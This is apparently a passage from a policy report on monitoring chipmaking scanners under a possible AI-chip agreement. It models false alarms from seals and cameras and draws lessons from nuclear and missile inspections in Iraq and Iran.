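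The repair shop's confirmation is the most useful of these records, because the host does not write it. If a crate never arrives, or the technicians find nothing wrong with the stage, the inspector has reason to question the original failure report. Engineers sometimes replace the wrong part, so one sound stage proves little, but five in a year from the same fab would be suspicious. The parties would also need a deadline for arrival, perhaps 60 days, because otherwise the host could divert a stage and list it as "in transit" indefinitely.

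Repairs can separate a module from its tag. If technicians replace the part of a stage that carries the tag, someone the inspector trusts should destroy the old tag and record a new one before the stage leaves the shop. If the stage is beyond repair, the same person should witness its destruction. Otherwise the host could keep a stage it claimed to have scrapped.

The return journey already produces some useful paperwork. The Dutch tax and customs service, Belastingdienst, has an application form for exporting controlled chipmaking equipment, software and technology. An exporter applying for an individual licence has to state the product, its value, the end user and the intended use, according to Nieuwsuur's exchange with the ministry. A global licence is less useful to an inspector because it can cover a series of products for several users over a year. In October 2025, 55 global licences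 were in force for exports to China, Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, across all industries. An agreement could require the serial number of each tracked module even on shipments under a global licence.

If the MATCH Act ended ASML's service in China, failed modules would no longer go to the foreign repair shop. Chinese fabs would have to rely more on local companies and independent engineers, whom the inspector might not consider free of the host's influence. The inspector would then have to examine failed modules in China, or accept that nobody outside that influence had confirmed the fault.

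The inspector can also use the individual records to check the total. Suppose the manufacturer has delivered 51 wafer stages to a host with 20 scanners, each of which holds two. The inspector finds 40 stages installed, five in storage and three at the repair shop, and has a record of one witnessed destruction. These add up to 49, so the host has to account for two missing stages even if every seal is intact.

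## How many false alarms would there be?

Almost all alarms would be false, meaning that an opening went unexplained although nobody had broken the agreement. If the parties sealed ten frequently opened covers on every operating EUV scanner, and 1% of openings went unexplained, inspectors would have to investigate about 408 openings a year. Sealing three rarely opened joints on each scanner instead would reduce that to about 19. Both figures come from a simple model with assumed failure rates, so the difference between them is more informative than either figure alone.

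### What sets off an alarm

Most openings that an electronic seal records would need no investigation. For example, when an engineer replaces a droplet generator, the host reports the job and the maintenance log shows the same times, so the inspector can treat the opening as declared.

A seal can also report an opening when nobody has touched the cover. A worn connector may interrupt the light in the loop for a second, which looks just like a very short opening, or the battery may run down. Somebody may also hit the loop by accident, for instance with a trolley. The inspector can close such a case if there is independent evidence, such as a low-battery warning from the day before or a picture of the trolley. Otherwise, it counts as an unexplained opening. Better records can therefore reduce the number of unexplained openings even if the seals stay the same.

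*Keeping watch* (Dorn 2011), a book on monitoring in UN peace operations, adds poor maintenance, incorrect installation or calibration, and untrained users to the causes of false alarms. Sensors also react to things they were not designed to detect. Outdoor motion sensors, for example, have traditionally been bad at telling intruders from wandering animals. In a fab, a motion-triggered camera would react to every engineer who walked past and every robot carrying wafers. Dorn recommends combining two types of sensor that react to different things, such as infrared and microwave.

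Combining detectors, however, means either missing more intrusions or investigating more false alarms. Suppose a seal and a camera each detect 90% of real intrusions, independently. An inspector who acts only when both raise an alarm will miss 19% of intrusions instead of 10%. An inspector who acts when either does will miss only 1%, but will have to investigate the false alarms from both. A reasonable compromise is to rely on the seal for alarms and use the camera's pictures to find out what caused them.

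### Measured failure rates

One measured failure rate comes from the IAEA's first digital cameras, which the agency began testing in 1996. *Lessons Learned in Testing of Safeguards Equipment*, by Pepper, Farnitano and colleagues, reports one camera failure in 170 unit-months of field tests (the number of cameras multiplied by the months each one ran). That is one failure in about 14 camera-years, or 7% a year. A single failure is weak evidence, though, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 39% a year.

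The field tests also missed a fault that appeared later. The IAEA approved the cameras in July 1998, and over the next year some of them changed the dates and times on their pictures or lost their settings. The designer suspected a faulty circuit and corrected for it in new software, but upgraded cameras failed in the same way between March and June 2000. That August, the Fraunhofer Institute in Germany reproduced the fault by bombarding a camera with neutrons. The IAEA had not mentioned radiation in its specifications, and it had installed cameras where neutron dose rates were high.

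A fab has no reactor, but it could have some other condition that nobody thought to specify. Wyle Laboratories, an American testing company, later found that the cameras withstood saturated air, one-second power dips and fast electrical pulses of 750 volts, but not 900-volt ones. The power supplies for a scanner's lasers and motors could conceivably produce such pulses, so the parties should measure the electrical noise next to a running scanner before they choose a device. Pepper and colleagues estimated that the independent tests cost less than a tenth of the overall expense. Finding and correcting the fault cost the American programme that supports the IAEA more than $500,000 on top of that.

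A wrong clock would be especially troublesome in a fab, because the inspector matches seal openings to the maintenance log by time. If a seal's clock jumped by three hours, every later opening would look undeclared. If one software fault affected every seal of the same model, the inspector could receive hundreds of false alarms in a week after years with very few.

Richter's standard is that a device should work without failure for as long as the inspector is away, for example three months. At 7% a year, about one camera in 57 would fail in that time. The IAEA's recent instruments have been much more reliable, failing less than once per thousand uses. If each use lasted three months, that would be less than 0.4% a year. But the IAEA figure combines cameras, seals and other instruments, so it does not give a separate rate for seals.

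The IAEA has reported how much time its automated picture-review software saves, but that doesn't measure how often the software is wrong. Even a low error rate would matter in a fab, because a camera that takes a picture every ten minutes takes 52,560 a year. If the software wrongly flagged one picture in a thousand, each camera would cause about 53 false alarms a year, and two cameras at each of 314 scanners would cause about 33,000. Inspectors would do better to use the software mainly on pictures taken around the time of an opening.

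### Ten covers or three joints

The expected number of unexplained openings a year is:

U = N × s × (m × f + r)

Here N is the number of machines, s is the number of seals on each, m is the number of times a year that engineers open each sealed closure, and f is the share of those openings that remain unexplained. The last term, r, is the chance that a seal fails or is damaged during the year in a way the inspector can't explain.

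Both examples set N at 314, ASML's count of EUV machines in use, which TechSpot reported. The other inputs are illustrative, with f and r both set at 1%.

If the parties seal ten covers on each scanner and engineers open each cover once a month, they need 3,140 seals and there are 37,680 declared openings a year. About 377 of those openings remain unexplained and another 31 seals fail, which makes 408 alarms a year. If the parties instead seal three joints on each scanner that engineers open once a year, they need 942 seals and there are 942 openings a year. Just over nine openings remain unexplained and just over nine seals fail, which makes about 19 alarms a year.

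The ten-cover plan would benefit most from better reporting and little from better seals, because more than nine-tenths of its alarms come from openings that nobody can explain. With the three-joint plan, half the alarms come from failed seals. That share would probably be higher in practice, because the estimate assumes that engineers open each joint once a year, and they almost never touch these joints. If they opened each one once a decade, there would be about ten alarms a year, nine of them from failed seals.

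The estimate of one opening a month may also be too high for ten covers on the same machine. Only the droplet generator comes close to that rate, and Silicon Canals mentions roughly one collector replacement a year, fewer than the pulse counts suggested. If engineers opened the ten covers four times a year on average, the total would fall from 408 to 157.

The ten-cover plan would involve more openings each year than the 26,000 seals the IAEA verified in 2023. Most of the IAEA's seals are also simpler than the electronic ones a scanner would need. Around 2006, according to Hymel, the agency used about 30,000 passive seals a year and about 2,000 powered ones.

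A closer comparison is Sweden's planned repository for spent fuel, where staff will seal transport casks before shipment and remove the seals on arrival, about once a day for several decades. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017), a Sandia paper, says that sending IAEA inspectors to handle every seal would be "an onerous burden". The ten-cover plan would produce about 103 openings a day, too many for inspectors to attend, so the host's engineers would have to open and close the seals themselves.

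The number of machines will also grow. An analyst quoted in Lapedus's *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* expects ASML to be able to build about 85 standard EUV scanners in 2027 and 110 in 2028. If ASML built and installed that many and no fab retired any, the total would rise by 195, or 62%, and the number of false alarms would rise by the same percentage.

DUV scanners would add even more false alarms. Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* reports an estimate by the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington group, that Chinese chipmakers have bought 343 immersion scanners since 2012. Nobody outside China seems to know how many of them still run. If all of them do, sealing them the same way would bring the total to 854 alarms a year for ten covers, or 39 for three joints.

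### How many of the alarms would be real?

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm comes from a real violation:

P(violation | alarm) = P(alarm | violation) × P(violation) / P(alarm)

Suppose there is one real violation a year and the seals have a 90% chance of detecting it. On average, that adds 0.9 real alarms a year to the false ones. Under the ten-cover plan, with 408 false alarms a year, the share of alarms that are real is 0.9 / (0.9 + 408), or about 0.2%. Inspectors would look into about 450 alarms for each real one. Under the three-joint plan, with 18.84 false alarms a year, the share is 0.9 / (0.9 + 18.84), or about 4.6%, which is one in 22.

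The table shows how the results change with f and r. The numbers of machines and openings stay the same, as does the assumption of one violation a year with a 90% chance of detection.

| Unexplained share (f) | Seal failures (r) | Ten covers: false alarms a year | Ten covers: share of alarms that are real | Three joints: false alarms a year | Three joints: share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
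| 1% | 1% | 408 | 0.2% | 19 | 4.6% |
| 5% | 1% | 1,915 | 0.05% | 57 | 1.6% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 69 | 1.3% | 10 | 8% |
| 1% | 7% | 597 | 0.15% | 75 | 1.2% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 380 | 0.2% | 10 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 41 | 2.2% | 2 | 32% |

Even with very reliable seals and records, most alarms would be false. A larger share would be real if cheating were more frequent. With ten violations a year and the original inputs, 2.2% of alarms would be real under the ten-cover plan and 32% under the three-joint plan.

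The comparison is somewhat unfair to the ten-cover plan, because it assumes that both plans detect 90% of violations. Seals on three joints would detect the removal of the projection optics, but not the theft of a wafer stage through an unsealed door. If half of all violations did not involve the three joints, the three-joint plan's chance of detecting a violation would fall to 45%, and the share of its alarms that were real would fall to 2.3%. Neither plan would raise an alarm over a false failure report.

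An alarm that is probably false can still be worth investigating, because further evidence can change the probability. Suppose an exit camera also shows an undeclared crate leaving that night, and that this happens in half of real violations but only 1% of false alarms. The crate is then 50 times as likely if the alarm is real. Seeing it would raise the probability of a violation from 4.6% to about 70% under the three-joint plan, but from 0.2% to only about 10% under the ten-cover plan.

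### Accounting for more openings

The host can make an opening easier to explain by announcing it in advance. The IAEA already has a procedure for this in nuclear plants, a "mailbox system" in which a plant declares its data and plans, and inspectors check them through short-notice or unannounced visits (IAEA, 2015). A fab could send a message to such a mailbox before each opening, naming the cover to be opened and the job to be done.

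Even ten minutes' notice would be useful, because it would show that the host had not made up the explanation after the inspector asked. Hosts could give that much notice of most unexpected repairs, since engineers usually have to diagnose a fault before they open anything. However, late notice of changed plans created extra work for inspectors at some facilities in five states in 2019, according to the IAEA (2020).

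Electronic seals help because they record when they were opened, and that time usually matches a single job in the log. If a passive seal is broken, the log might list five jobs since the last visit that could explain it, and the engineers might not remember which one broke the seal. A remote connection would let the inspector ask them the next morning, but the host would have to agree to it, and some states have refused to let nuclear safeguards data leave the country this way.

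The manufacturer's service records are a further check. ASML engineers are present whenever a fab replaces an EUV scanner's collector mirror, according to Silicon Canals, so each of these openings should have a service report. Small jobs by the fab's own staff would have no such report, and neither would any job in China under the MATCH Act.

Suppose the host forgets to announce 5% of openings, the manufacturer has no report for a fifth of those, and the camera's pictures are unclear for half of the openings with neither an announcement nor a report. That leaves 0.5% of all openings unexplained, and the ten-cover plan's total falls from 408 to 220. However, the records may fail together, because an engineer who hurries to fix a fault at three in the morning is more likely to forget the announcement and less likely to call the manufacturer.

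A host could also reduce the number of unexplained openings by announcing far more openings than it plans to make. If it announced that engineers might open any cover on any weekday, every opening on those days would match an announcement, including one made during a theft. The agreement should therefore require narrow time windows, perhaps of two hours, and the inspector should count the announcements that were not followed by an opening. A fab that announced 50 jobs and carried out ten should have to explain why the other 40 did not happen.

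### Harmless alarms as a tactic

A host that planned to cheat could gain from causing many harmless alarms beforehand. Each would take up inspectors' time and make the next one seem less serious. Dorn describes how the parties to peace agreements often test the limits of what the UN can verify, then complain of interference or spying. A host could easily test the inspector in a fab, for instance by having an engineer disconnect a loop for a minute and blame a faulty connector. It would learn how quickly the inspector reacted and which excuses worked. After a year of false alarms, it could also argue that the seals were useless and ask for their removal.

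If hosts caused 200 extra alarms a year under the three-joint plan, the share of alarms that were real would fall from 4.6% to 0.4%. Inspectors would also have more alarms to check. In 2023, IAEA inspectors spent 14,302 days in the field on 3,136 verifications, or about four and a half days each. At that rate, checking the three-joint plan's 19 alarms would take 86 days, and checking 219 would take about 1,000. Checking the ten-cover plan's 408 alarms would take about 1,860 days even if every host were honest.

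An inspector can limit this tactic by looking at the number of alarms from each fab as well as their causes. Under the three-joint plan, a fab with 20 scanners would have about 1.2 unexplained openings a year. Chance alone would produce six or more in only about one year in 670. The parties could therefore agree that a sixth unexplained opening in a year leads to a full inspection, whatever excuses the host gives, so that a host who kept causing harmless alarms would bring on the inspection it wanted to avoid.

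This works less well for the ten-cover plan. The same fab would have about 26 unexplained openings a year, and an honest one would reach 36 about once in 28 years. A host could therefore add ten in a single year without looking very suspicious. The inspector would have to look for extra openings year after year, or for alarms that clustered around one machine or one shift. A bad batch of seals might also cause such a cluster at an honest fab, so the inspector should replace the seals with another model and see whether the alarms stop.

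### After an unexplained opening

An unexplained opening should prompt questions before an accusation. The same is true of missed inspection goals in the nuclear field. The IAEA sets goals for how much of a state's nuclear material inspectors check and how promptly, and FDD (2017), a Washington think tank, stresses that missing a goal is not in itself evidence of diversion.

If almost all alarms are false, announcing each one would also be a mistake. Dorn lists several ways to report a possible violation, from informing only the party responsible to sending all the evidence to every party. In a fab, the inspector could first ask the host privately and give it perhaps three days to reply. The other parties would hear about the case only if the answer was unsatisfactory, though they should receive the yearly totals for every fab.

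If the records do not settle the matter, the inspector has to examine the machine. Even with nuclear material, remeasuring is not always conclusive. In 2019, the operators' measurements in 21 accounting areas showed bias, poor quality or poor bookkeeping. The amounts of material unaccounted for were statistically significant, but the IAEA found no sign of diversion.

Checking a scanner's most important parts could restore some confidence, although a scanner has no single quantity that an inspector could measure again. The inspector could read the tags on the stages and laser, compare the surface of the optics housing with earlier photographs, and fit new seals. Comparing a new test wafer with one kept from the first inspection might also show whether the same lens was still inside, because each projection lens has its own small optical errors, which affect the printed pattern. However, engineers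 adjust the optics to correct such errors, so the parties would first have to find out whether a lens remained recognisable after years of use.

These checks can show the machine's current state, but not what it did while the record was interrupted. If a host had promised to keep a scanner switched off and the seal on its power switch failed for 48 hours, finding the switch off afterwards would not rule out secret production. The inspector could still calculate that a scanner that exposes 150 wafers an hour made at most 7,200 exposures in that time. Each wafer needs many exposures before its chips are finished. The laser's pulse counter could narrow this down if the host could not reset it.

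Sometimes the inspector will not be able to examine the machine, for instance because the fab can't stop production for weeks. The IAEA had a comparable problem after the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. By the end of 2019 it had re-verified about 83% of the site's nuclear material, but the rest was inside three damaged reactors that nobody could enter. The agency monitored the site with cameras, radiation detectors and frequent short-notice inspections so that nobody could remove the material undetected. In a fab, cameras at the exits could similarly detect removals until the next planned shutdown, when the inspector could look inside the machine.

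All of this depends on the host's cooperation. In 2019, the IAEA needed extra effort in 21 states to get the clarification or support it wanted. If access ends completely, inspectors cannot resolve even simple questions. The IAEA stopped verification under its safeguards agreement with Iran after 28 February 2026, and by June it could not report the status of the country's centrifuges and related equipment (Institute for Science and International Security, 2026).

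The inspector should also be able to report a weaker conclusion without alleging a violation. The IAEA may conclude that all nuclear material in a state remained in peaceful use, or only that the declared material did. It must address every anomaly it found before reaching the stronger conclusion. Libya received only the weaker one for 2019 because the agency still could not verify what had happened to some material that Libya had declared earlier. If a scanner had been opened without explanation, an inspector could similarly report that the machine was present and its main modules matched their tags, but that nobody could verify how it was used between two dates.

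## What happened when inspectors monitored working production machines?

Inspectors have monitored working production machines in Iraq and Iran. In both countries, the tags, seals and cameras were useful only while the host cooperated. In Iraq they were part of a system that seems to have deterred banned missile work until the inspectors left in December 1998. In Iran the cameras filmed the manufacture of centrifuge parts, but Iran kept the recordings. Some Japanese manufacturers go further and build machine tools that stop working if moved.

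### Tags and cameras in Iraqi factories

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council banned Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or ballistic missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. The IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), had to find and destroy the other weapons and then monitor Iraqi industry so that production did not restart. Its successor, UNMOVIC, carried out inspections in Iraq only from 2002 until March 2003.

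Much of this industry was legal, which made it hard to monitor. Iraq was still allowed to build short-range missiles, and according to UNMOVIC's *Twenty-eighth quarterly report* (2007), missiles on either side of a range limit require essentially the same technologies and processes. Inspectors call equipment with both permitted and banned uses dual-use. A scanner is also dual-use, because it can print phone chips or AI chips.

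UNSCOM's inspectors first visited each factory to list its important machines and write a plan for monitoring them. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995), by July 1994 they had tagged 182 pieces of missile-related equipment and installed 41 cameras at 15 sites. The system went into operation that September, after a month of tests. In the chemical industry they tagged 240 pieces of equipment, such as reaction vessels and distillation columns, and installed 30 cameras at six sites and automatic air samplers at eight. Missile inspectors based in Baghdad made 178 inspections in about six months.

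*The Ongoing Monitoring System*, the Iraqi government's account, reports that the number of monitored sites rose from 110 in 1994 to 595 at the end of 1998. It gives totals of 130 cameras at 29 sites and 11,105 stickers and seals. The account is openly hostile to the inspectors, so the government had a reason to make the burden look heavy, and the camera sites it lists by type add up to 26, not 29. But the scale is plausible. UNMOVIC's spokesman, Ewen Buchanan, said that the agency had tagged thousands of pieces of equipment, including fermenters that could be used to make anthrax, according to RFE/RL's *Iraq* (2004).

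A fab agreement could need many more cameras than were used in Iraq. Two cameras for each of the 314 EUV scanners in use would make 628, nearly five times Iraq's total, not counting any for DUV scanners. But the scanners are in far fewer buildings than Iraq's 595 sites.

Because the missiles were tagged, inspectors could check a sample instead of every one. Three times a year, they picked a random 10% of Iraq's operational missiles and looked for changes that would extend their range. By April 1995 they had found none. The same method could work for scanner modules. If a host had altered five of 100 tagged wafer stages, a random check of ten would include at least one altered stage about 42% of the time. Three such checks in a year would raise the chance to about 80%, though the inspector would still have to recognise the alteration.

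### What the cameras showed

Inspectors in Baghdad could see the cameras' pictures almost immediately. *Lessons from UNSCOM and IAEA regarding remote monitoring and air sampling* (1996), a Sandia paper, explains that radio links connected the factories to a monitoring centre in the city. Tucker's *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (1996) describes an operations centre there that monitored dozens of factories by closed-circuit video.

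The cameras generally worked well, but UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* reports that they had several faults, especially early on. Bright sunlight blinded some cameras at certain times of day, dust covered lenses, power failures left rooms dark at night, and intense heat stopped some locations from sending signals. A cleanroom would have almost none of these problems, though people and equipment would often block the view.

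Iraq's behaviour was a bigger problem than the weather. When inspectors aimed a camera at a particular machine, Iraq often avoided using it. The cameras still had some benefit, since an idle machine makes nothing banned. But Iraq could move the work to a machine without a camera, because many of the tools used to make missile parts were common.

A fab could not avoid its scanners so easily, because they are scarce and each idle one reduces output. However, if the inspector put cameras on only some scanners, the host could send the wafers it wanted to hide to the others. The agreement would therefore have to cover all of a fab's scanners that could do the restricted work.

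Some of the most useful pictures showed activity other than production. Cameras that filmed vehicles entering and leaving a factory gave inspectors some idea of how busy it was. Others helped inspectors see whether Iraq was preparing for a visit, or were useful when Iraq moved equipment out because it expected an air strike. This supports the case for putting cameras at a fab's exits.

UNMOVIC found cameras more useful at missile sites than at biological ones. A likely reason is that a missile motor is large and distinctive, whereas a fermenter looks the same whatever is growing in it. According to UNMOVIC, a legitimate biological plant needs only very minor adjustments to produce a weapon, and its owner can reverse them afterwards. Inspectors did not detect that Iraq had used a vaccine plant in this way. A scanner is more like a fermenter than a missile factory, because a camera outside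 it cannot show which pattern it is printing.

At Al Hakam, another biological plant, a spray drier helped expose Iraq's deception. Iraq said the factory made animal feed and a bacterial pesticide, but Tucker explains that the drier could produce particles too fine to settle on crops and about the right size for people to breathe deep into their lungs. Documents later confirmed that Iraq had intended the factory for biological weapons, and UNSCOM blew it up in June 1996.

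It took someone who knew what a pesticide factory needs to notice that the particles were the wrong size, which no camera would have detected. In a fab, the equivalent might be an engineer who notices that wafers go through the scanner far more often than the declared chip requires. Such people could be hard to find. UNMOVIC reports that inspectors who knew missiles in general, but not the exact model they were inspecting, sometimes misjudged it. Inspecting immersion scanners might therefore require experience working on them, and most people with that experience work for the manufacturers or the fabs.

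UNMOVIC says that reviewing the cameras' pictures also took considerable time and manpower. According to Iraq's account, the team responsible for the cameras carried out 1,655 inspections between August 1994 and December 1998. If the team visited only the 29 sites with cameras, that was about one visit a month to each.

### Permission to move a machine

Iraq had to notify the inspectors before it moved any monitored equipment, even within the same site. Such a rule keeps tags useful, because an inspector who finds a tagged machine missing can check whether the host announced the move. According to *The Ongoing Monitoring System*, however, replies to Iraq's requests usually came too late and caused economic losses. The paper does not include the inspectors' side of this complaint.

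Iraq also submitted declarations for its sites twice a year, monthly reports from some of them, and quarterly reports on what the machines under camera surveillance had produced. The twice-yearly declarations alone filled many thousands of pages. Each monitored site had a liaison officer whose only job was to handle these demands. UNMOVIC admits that inspectors collected much information they never used. Vague phrases in the forms, such as "capable of being modified", confused both the inspectors and the Iraqis. UNMOVIC recommends asking for less information and concentrating on key points.

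A fab could not wait for permission in this way. A fab with 20 scanners, each with ten sealed covers that are opened once a month, would have 200 openings a month. If a scanner stood idle for a day each time while the host waited for a reply, the fab would lose 200 of its 600 scanner-days that month. Engineers would reduce the loss by doing several jobs at once, but no fab would accept a loss close to that size.

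The host should therefore only have to give notice of routine module exchanges. The agreement could require permission for rarer events, such as moving a whole scanner or removing its projection optics, and set a deadline for the inspector's reply. If the inspector missed the deadline, the host could do the work and record it with a camera.

Retired equipment needs rules as well. Under UN supervision, Iraq cut a V-shaped piece out of a bowl for mixing missile propellant and out of two casting chambers. The inspectors thought this had made the equipment unusable, but Iraq later welded metal into the gaps and could use it again. UNMOVIC concluded that inspectors should make sure destruction is irreversible. Cutting through a decommissioned scanner's frame might similarly leave the most valuable parts, such as the lenses and laser, in working order.

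### Did tags and cameras stop the banned work?

According to UNMOVIC, Iraq tried to conceal several banned missile projects in 1992 and 1993, when UN inspectors were already visiting the country, but stopped them once the full monitoring system was working. UNMOVIC judges that Iraq did no banned missile work from about 1994 to 1998 and resumed it only between 1999 and 2002, when inspectors were absent.

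The timing suggests that monitoring had an effect, because the work stopped when monitoring began and resumed after it ended. Economic sanctions are a weaker explanation, because they were in force in all three periods. Senior Iraqis also said that inspections had deterred them, including Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's military industries before he defected to Jordan in 1995. However, UNMOVIC was judging a system that it had inherited and wanted to see continued.

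The effect of the tags and cameras is much harder to judge, because they arrived at nearly the same time as the resident inspectors. Iraq counted 11,164 inspections between August 1994 and mid-December 1998, or about seven a day. By its figures, only 29 of the 595 monitored sites (about 5%) had cameras, including 15 of the 43 missile sites. Managers at the other 28 missile sites still had to expect visits without notice.

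The tags evidently did not deter Iraq once inspectors were no longer coming to read them. The tags presumably stayed on the machines when the inspectors left in December 1998, yet Iraq went on to develop the Al Samoud 2, a missile that UNMOVIC later judged to be banned, and nearly doubled the range of some of its cruise missiles.

Tags and cameras were therefore probably useful mainly for supporting the visits. An inspector with a list of tagged machines could quickly check whether any were missing, and cameras could suggest where to look next. The UN's 1995 report says that no single element of the system would have been enough to provide confidence. The Sandia paper likewise concludes that remote monitoring cannot replace trained inspectors on site. The Iraqi case does not support using seals and cameras as a cheap substitute for access to fabs.

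When inspectors returned in late 2002, they resumed tagging. UN News' *UN monitors continue inspections at Al Samoud 2 missile sites in Iraq* describes one team tagging missiles and warheads while others tagged the equipment used to make them. The inspectors left again before the American-led invasion of March 2003, and their knowledge quickly went out of date. By September 2004, at least 42 engines from banned missiles had turned up in scrapyards outside Iraq, according to RFE/RL. Buchanan said that the agency still had a snapshot of the country's equipment, but that it was becoming less useful as more sites were destroyed.

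Conditions in Iraq were also very different from those a fab agreement would create. Iraq had just lost a war, and inspectors could go anywhere at any time with the Security Council's backing. UNMOVIC considered those powers unlikely to be a model for later inspections. China or the United States would have to consent to inspections and could withdraw.

Iraq also accused the inspectors of spying. It says they passed information to the United States, which used it to choose targets for air strikes in 1998. UNMOVIC acknowledges a strong perception that UNSCOM had been under American influence. It responded by employing its own headquarters staff instead of borrowing them from governments, and by accepting intelligence without giving any in return. A Chinese fab would probably want similar guarantees, particularly if many inspectors had worked for Western manufacturers.

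### Choosing a few critical points

UNSCOM tried to list and watch all the parts of each missile and all the means of making and testing them, which took many inspectors and devices. UNMOVIC later proposed concentrating on "critical points", meaning steps or machines that a manufacturer can't easily avoid and that give inspectors useful data. It developed this method after leaving Iraq, so inspectors never tested it there.

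Solid-fuel missile motors are its simplest example. Workers mix the propellant, cast it into a rocket case and let it harden. Many workshops could make the case, so monitoring case production would take a lot of effort and reveal little. The mixer and the casting chamber are specialised and rare, and usually stand close together. Inspectors can monitor either one to learn how much propellant the factory makes. At the casting step they can also learn how many motors it makes and how large they are, so UNMOVIC would concentrate its inspectors there.

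Liquid-fuel engines require more monitoring. Ordinary machine tools in different workshops can make their many parts, but UNMOVIC identifies four kinds of specialised equipment: flow-forming machines (which shape metal tubes), vacuum furnaces for joining parts, balancing machines, and test stands for the engine's pumps. Unlike the two steps for solid fuel, all four matter equally, and inspectors would have to cover all of them. Useful critical points were hard to find for small unmanned aircraft because so many of the parts are sold commercially.

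A scanner meets the first part of the definition very well, because nobody can make advanced chips in quantity without one and each fab has only a few. It meets the second part less well, because its output shows how many wafers the fab is exposing but not what kind of chip they will become. Inspectors could learn that at the packaging stage, where a manufacturer joins an AI chip to its high-bandwidth memory. Packaging resembles the final assembly of a missile, which UNMOVIC also lists as a critical point because it brings several components together. An agreement limited to AI chips might therefore need monitoring at both the scanner, to measure the fab's capacity, and the packaging plant, to determine how the fab used it.

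Equipment that looks essential to production can also turn out to be replaceable. UNMOVIC describes how Iraq made large quantities of chemical weapons, though inefficiently, with groups of small pilot-scale units instead of industrial equipment. Similarly, chipmakers that could not buy EUV scanners have exposed each wafer several times in a DUV scanner. Inspectors who monitored only EUV scanners because they were the best machines would miss chips made this way.

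Before installing a sensor at a critical point, UNMOVIC suggests also asking whether it will provide the information needed, how difficult it is to install, whether it will interfere with the work, and how easily somebody could compromise it. In 2007, UNMOVIC was exploring whether to record a machine's vibration or sound during declared work and use the recording as a fingerprint. A later change in the pattern would suggest that the machine was doing something else. In a fab, a vibration sensor on a scanner's pumps in the sub-fab might show whether the scanner was running without revealing anything about the chips. It would probably not distinguish one chip design from another.

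Sensors and cameras cannot settle whether a product is banned when the rule itself is unclear. The Security Council set the missile range limit at 150 kilometres but did not say how much payload or fuel to assume when calculating range. UNMOVIC had to call in a panel of outside experts to decide that the Al Samoud 2 was banned. Experts who met to assess another missile, the Al Fatah, could not reach a conclusion even with computer simulations, because they lacked detailed information. A fab could similarly make chips just below an agreement's performance limit, and camera footage would not help decide whether they counted as AI chips.

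### Centrifuge workshops in Iran

The machines that the IAEA monitored in Iran made rotor tubes and bellows for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed. The rotor tube is the part that spins, and bellows are flexible joints between sections of the tube. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted this monitoring, which was meant to prevent it from secretly building centrifuges for use elsewhere.

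In February 2021, Iran stopped giving the IAEA the recordings from these cameras. The cameras kept running, but Iran stored the data and said it would hand them over if the other parties lifted sanctions. In June 2021, an attack damaged the workshop at Karaj, near Tehran. Iran removed the four cameras there, including one that the attack had destroyed. When inspectors examined its remains, the recordings were missing. Iran did not agree to new cameras until December.

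Production moved to another site in January 2022, and the machines at Karaj stood idle. Inspectors sealed them and then removed the cameras. On 4 April, Iran told the agency that it had moved all the machines to a location at Natanz, a few hundred kilometres away. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) records that inspectors checked them the same day. All were still under seal, so they were not operating.

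The seals had shown that the machines were idle, but they moved with the machines, as a seal on a scanner's door would. Whether this matters depends on the agreement. The IAEA mainly needed to know whether the machines were producing parts, and it could check that just as well at Natanz.

On 9 April, Iran asked the IAEA to install cameras at the new location. The agency finished the work on 12 April and only then removed the seals, so there was no interval in which somebody could have used the machines unobserved. Iran said that day that it would use them to make rotor tubes and bellows, and they were due to start on 13 April. The same order would suit a scanner that a host wanted to bring back into production. If the host wanted to shut a scanner down, inspectors could seal it before removing the cameras.

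But the IAEA learned nothing from the new cameras at the time. The agency understood that Iran would store the recordings and release them only if Iran resumed its commitments under the nuclear deal. The table shows how little the agency could learn while the machines were working.

| Period | Devices on the machines | What the IAEA could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Until February 2021 | Cameras at Karaj | It received the recordings |
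| February to June 2021 | Cameras at Karaj | Nothing unless Iran released the recordings |
| June to December 2021 | None | Nothing |
| December 2021 to January 2022 | New cameras at Karaj | Nothing unless Iran released the recordings |
| January to April 2022 | Seals | The machines were idle |
| April to June 2022 | Cameras at Natanz | Nothing unless Iran released the recordings |

After February 2021, the seals were the only devices from which inspectors could get results, because they could examine the seals on the spot. A camera is better suited to a working machine, but only if the inspector can see its pictures. Iran's case shows the risk of keeping a fab's pictures in encrypted storage and leaving the conditions for opening it to later negotiations. The host could use access to the recordings as leverage, and the inspector would not know whether they contained anything suspicious.

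In June 2022, after the IAEA's board criticised Iran over a separate matter, Iran removed the cameras it had accepted under the nuclear deal. The cameras at Natanz had been running for about eight weeks. The agency later reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about the production and stock of centrifuges, rotor tubes and bellows. In May 2023 the agency installed cameras at workshops in Isfahan, but Iran kept those recordings too.

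Inspectors' access worsened after Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites, including the workshop at Karaj, in June 2025. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, and verification under its safeguards agreement stopped after February 2026.

Even if Iran released every recording, none would cover the months without cameras. Inspectors could find and count the machines, but the parts those machines had made would be somewhere else. A gap in monitoring a scanner would leave a similar problem, because the chips made during the gap would keep working long after the inspector had fitted new seals.

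The Iranian machines were far easier to move than an EUV scanner, and were due to start work nine days after Iran reported their arrival. An inspector who lost sight of a scanner for a few weeks could be fairly confident of finding it in the same place, but would know no more about what it had produced than the IAEA knew about the Iranian machines' output.

### Machine tools that lock when moved

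Some machine tools can cut metal precisely enough to make parts for centrifuges or missiles, so governments require export licences for them. A licence may restrict a machine to a named site. Japanese manufacturers such as DMG Mori fit some of these machines with relocation detectors to make it harder for buyers to move them.

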